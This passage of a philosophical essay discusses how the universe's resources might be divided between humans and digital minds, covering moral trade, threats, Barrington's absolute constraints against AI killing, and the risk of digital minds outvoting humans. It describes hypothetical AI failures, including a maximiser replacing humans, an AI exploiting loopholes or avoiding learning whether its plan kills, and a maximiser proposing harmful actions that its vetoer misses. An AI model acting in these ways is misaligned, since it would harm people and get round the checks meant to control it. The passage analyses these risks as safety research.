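Even people who are certain of their views can make a deal with people who disagree. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both sides think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, Bob might start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter.

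In their 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to the universe. Suppose most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. If the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, both groups get almost everything they want.

Trade works best when people want different things. One group may care about our own solar system and another about total resources anywhere. Some may want benefits soon, while others don't mind waiting billions of years. Two groups can also benefit from the same resources. Suppose hedonists want blissful minds, others want wise ones, and a mind that is both gives each group 90 per cent of the value of its ideal mind. Filling the universe with such minds would give each group 90 per cent of what it wants, while dividing the universe in half would give each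 50 per cent. Superintelligent advisers could find deals like this and enforce the contracts.

Groups gain much less from trade when each wants as much as possible of something incompatible with what the other wants. Two groups that worship different gods may have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar. The outcome then depends mainly on how many resources people with the correct view start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If this held for followers of the correct view, and one person in 1,000 was a follower, they would make up one in 100 of those competing for most of the galaxies, and might end up with about 1 per cent of those galaxies.

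Threats could destroy the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the result is worse by his standards than if Alice had never been involved.

A future could lose more than half its value if even a small share of its resources went to carrying out threats. MacAskill calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, and tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Suppose a civilisation uses 95 per cent of its resources perfectly and 5 per cent to carry out threats that cause suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the future achieves 95 − 50 = 45 per cent of the best feasible value, which is too little to be mostly great.

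Without threatening anyone, one group can also do things that another considers terrible, such as filling a reserve with wild animals that suffer. Dividing up space leaves each group free to do what the other finds worst.

How much trade can achieve also depends on which moral view is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach roughly these conclusions:

| The correct view | Mostly great future if some threats are carried out | Mostly great future if nobody carries out threats |
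|---|---|---|
| Subtracts bad from good, then caps the result, with no heavy weight on bad | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but with heavy weight on bad | Unlikely | Likely |
| Caps good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Has no cap on good | Uncertain or unlikely | Unlikely, unless other views want compatible things |

The original proposal belongs in the last row. Trade could satisfy people who want a pleasant galaxy, but probably not a welfare maximiser who has to share the remaining galaxies with other maximisers.

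Institutions could prevent good deals too. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may not be among theirs. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. An agreement could be easier to reach early, because people today might settle for a comfortable life, but once they are enormously rich, their remaining wants may have no limit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes a related case from the standpoint of people who mainly want to reduce suffering, and recommends tolerance, democracy and stronger global institutions.

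### Forbidding the AI to kill, whatever the gain

A more direct way to protect humans is to forbid the AI to kill them. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute constraints, which rule out certain acts however much value they would produce. In one of its cases, the resources that make 100 humans happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries happy, each ten times as happy as a human. An unconstrained maximiser would replace the humans, because this would produce 100,000 times as much happiness. An AI with an absolute duty not to kill could agree that the outcome would be better and still refuse to kill the humans.

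Designers could instead try to make the AI believe that humans are more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks this is dangerous if the belief is false. A capable AI might discover the truth, and if it couldn't revise the belief, it would draw further false conclusions. For example, it might decide that human DNA makes us valuable and replace us with unfeeling creatures that carry it.

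A constraint also protects against errors in the goal. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a faulty goal would lead it to this conclusion and a 0.1 per cent chance that the killing would be justified. If those are the only explanations, an AI that reaches this conclusion has about a 99 per cent chance of being wrong.

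The main difficulty is that almost everything a powerful AI does carries some risk of killing someone. A ban on any such risk would stop it from doing almost anything, while a ban only on certain killing would allow a 99 per cent risk. Barrington proposes that the AI estimate how seriously each option would violate its duties in expectation, round the result, and compare welfare only between options with the same rounded score. If the AI rounds expected killings to the nearest tenth, a 1 per cent chance of killing one person counts as zero. A 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people counts as ten million deaths, so the AI would avoid it if it had a safer option.

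Rounding has strange effects, as Barrington shows with Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at a woman. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in place, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie may take a 1 per cent risk of killing, so he should fire. Yet if he knew the loaded chamber was in place, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew it wasn't, firing would be pointless. Barrington thinks a believer in absolute duties can accept this. But it could give an AI a reason to avoid finding out whether its plan will kill someone.

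Small risks also add up. An AI could divide one certain killing into 100 steps, each with a 1 per cent risk. Barrington suggests rounding risks more finely once the AI has taken some. For an AI that operates for billions of years, this might eventually rule out nearly every action. If it chooses one plan for the whole future instead, it may pick whichever plan kills the fewest people, even if that plan produces hardly any welfare.

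A duty not to kill doesn't determine how many resources people get, either. The AI could keep everyone alive on one planet and discourage them from having children. It might also look for loopholes, such as making people so miserable that they kill themselves. Barrington accepts that designers would have to specify the duties precisely and train the AI to follow them. One design combines a maximiser that proposes actions with a vetoer that blocks unacceptable ones. The maximiser should learn to stop proposing actions that the vetoer blocks, but it might also find harmful ones that the vetoer fails to recognise.

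### Keeping the agreement once humans are outnumbered

Policy C may be easier to accept in advance than to maintain. If digital minds can copy themselves easily, applying familiar principles of fairness could undo it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a tax-funded basic income for everyone. As the digital population grows, an equal payment shrinks until humans can't live on it. If the money instead goes wherever it does the most good, it might fund another year of life for a digital mind rather than another day for a human. And if every mind has one vote, digital minds would outnumber human voters and control taxes and property.

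Protecting humans might therefore require limits on the reproduction or political rights of more efficient minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not be discriminatory if we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. Suppose people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Societies would probably set quotas, or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. Someone who could copy themselves might have to share a single vote with their copies.

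This justifies equal restrictions on rapid copying, but not a permanent human claim to two million galaxies. Partiality towards our own community doesn't clearly justify such a claim either, because digital minds that work with us every day might belong to that community more than human strangers on the other side of the world do.

Force could preserve a division of resources whether or not it is just. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself exactly and compare itself with stored backups. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because they are so far apart, so whoever first settles a region might keep it for ever. Either mechanism could protect a reserve for humans, but it could equally protect a dictatorship.

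Enforcement can also do more harm than it prevents. In another of Forethought's examples, a world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make every surviving future 5 per cent worse. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare the result to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

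But it may be wrong to design minds to agree. Many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them obedient, even though parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between digital minds and children. A digital mind may have no natural preferences for its designers to leave alone, so they have to choose some. Designers might also be able to add respect for humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child could feel.

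These points may show that designing such preferences is permissible, but the minds' agreement is weak evidence that the division is fair. Designers could use the same method to make minds that agree to slavery. The division would have to be defensible to minds whose opinions nobody had chosen.

### Who has the authority to decide

Barrington argues that a few engineers have no right to create technology that would destroy the lives and communities of people around the world. We don't let elected officials do whatever they think will maximise value, and he thinks similar limits should apply to people who build a superintelligence. His argument is a good reason to reject policy B even if it would produce the most welfare. It also raises doubts about policy C, because a company would be giving away 99.99 per cent of the accessible universe, which nobody had given it.

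Letting all of humanity decide would be fairer, but humans are one of the parties to the dispute. The super-beneficiaries can't take part before they exist, and once they do, they may be too numerous for humans to have any real influence. Someone could represent their interests in advance, but humans would have to choose the representative.

Forethought proposes postponing some of these decisions. Governments could temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space, and treaties on space and the rights of digital minds could expire unless the parties renew them. Forethought also recommends spreading control of advanced AI so that no country or company dominates. Temporary rules give people time to correct mistakes, but they offer humans less security than a permanent division would. If digital minds can vote when an agreement comes up for renewal, humans may no longer have enough votes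 to renew it.
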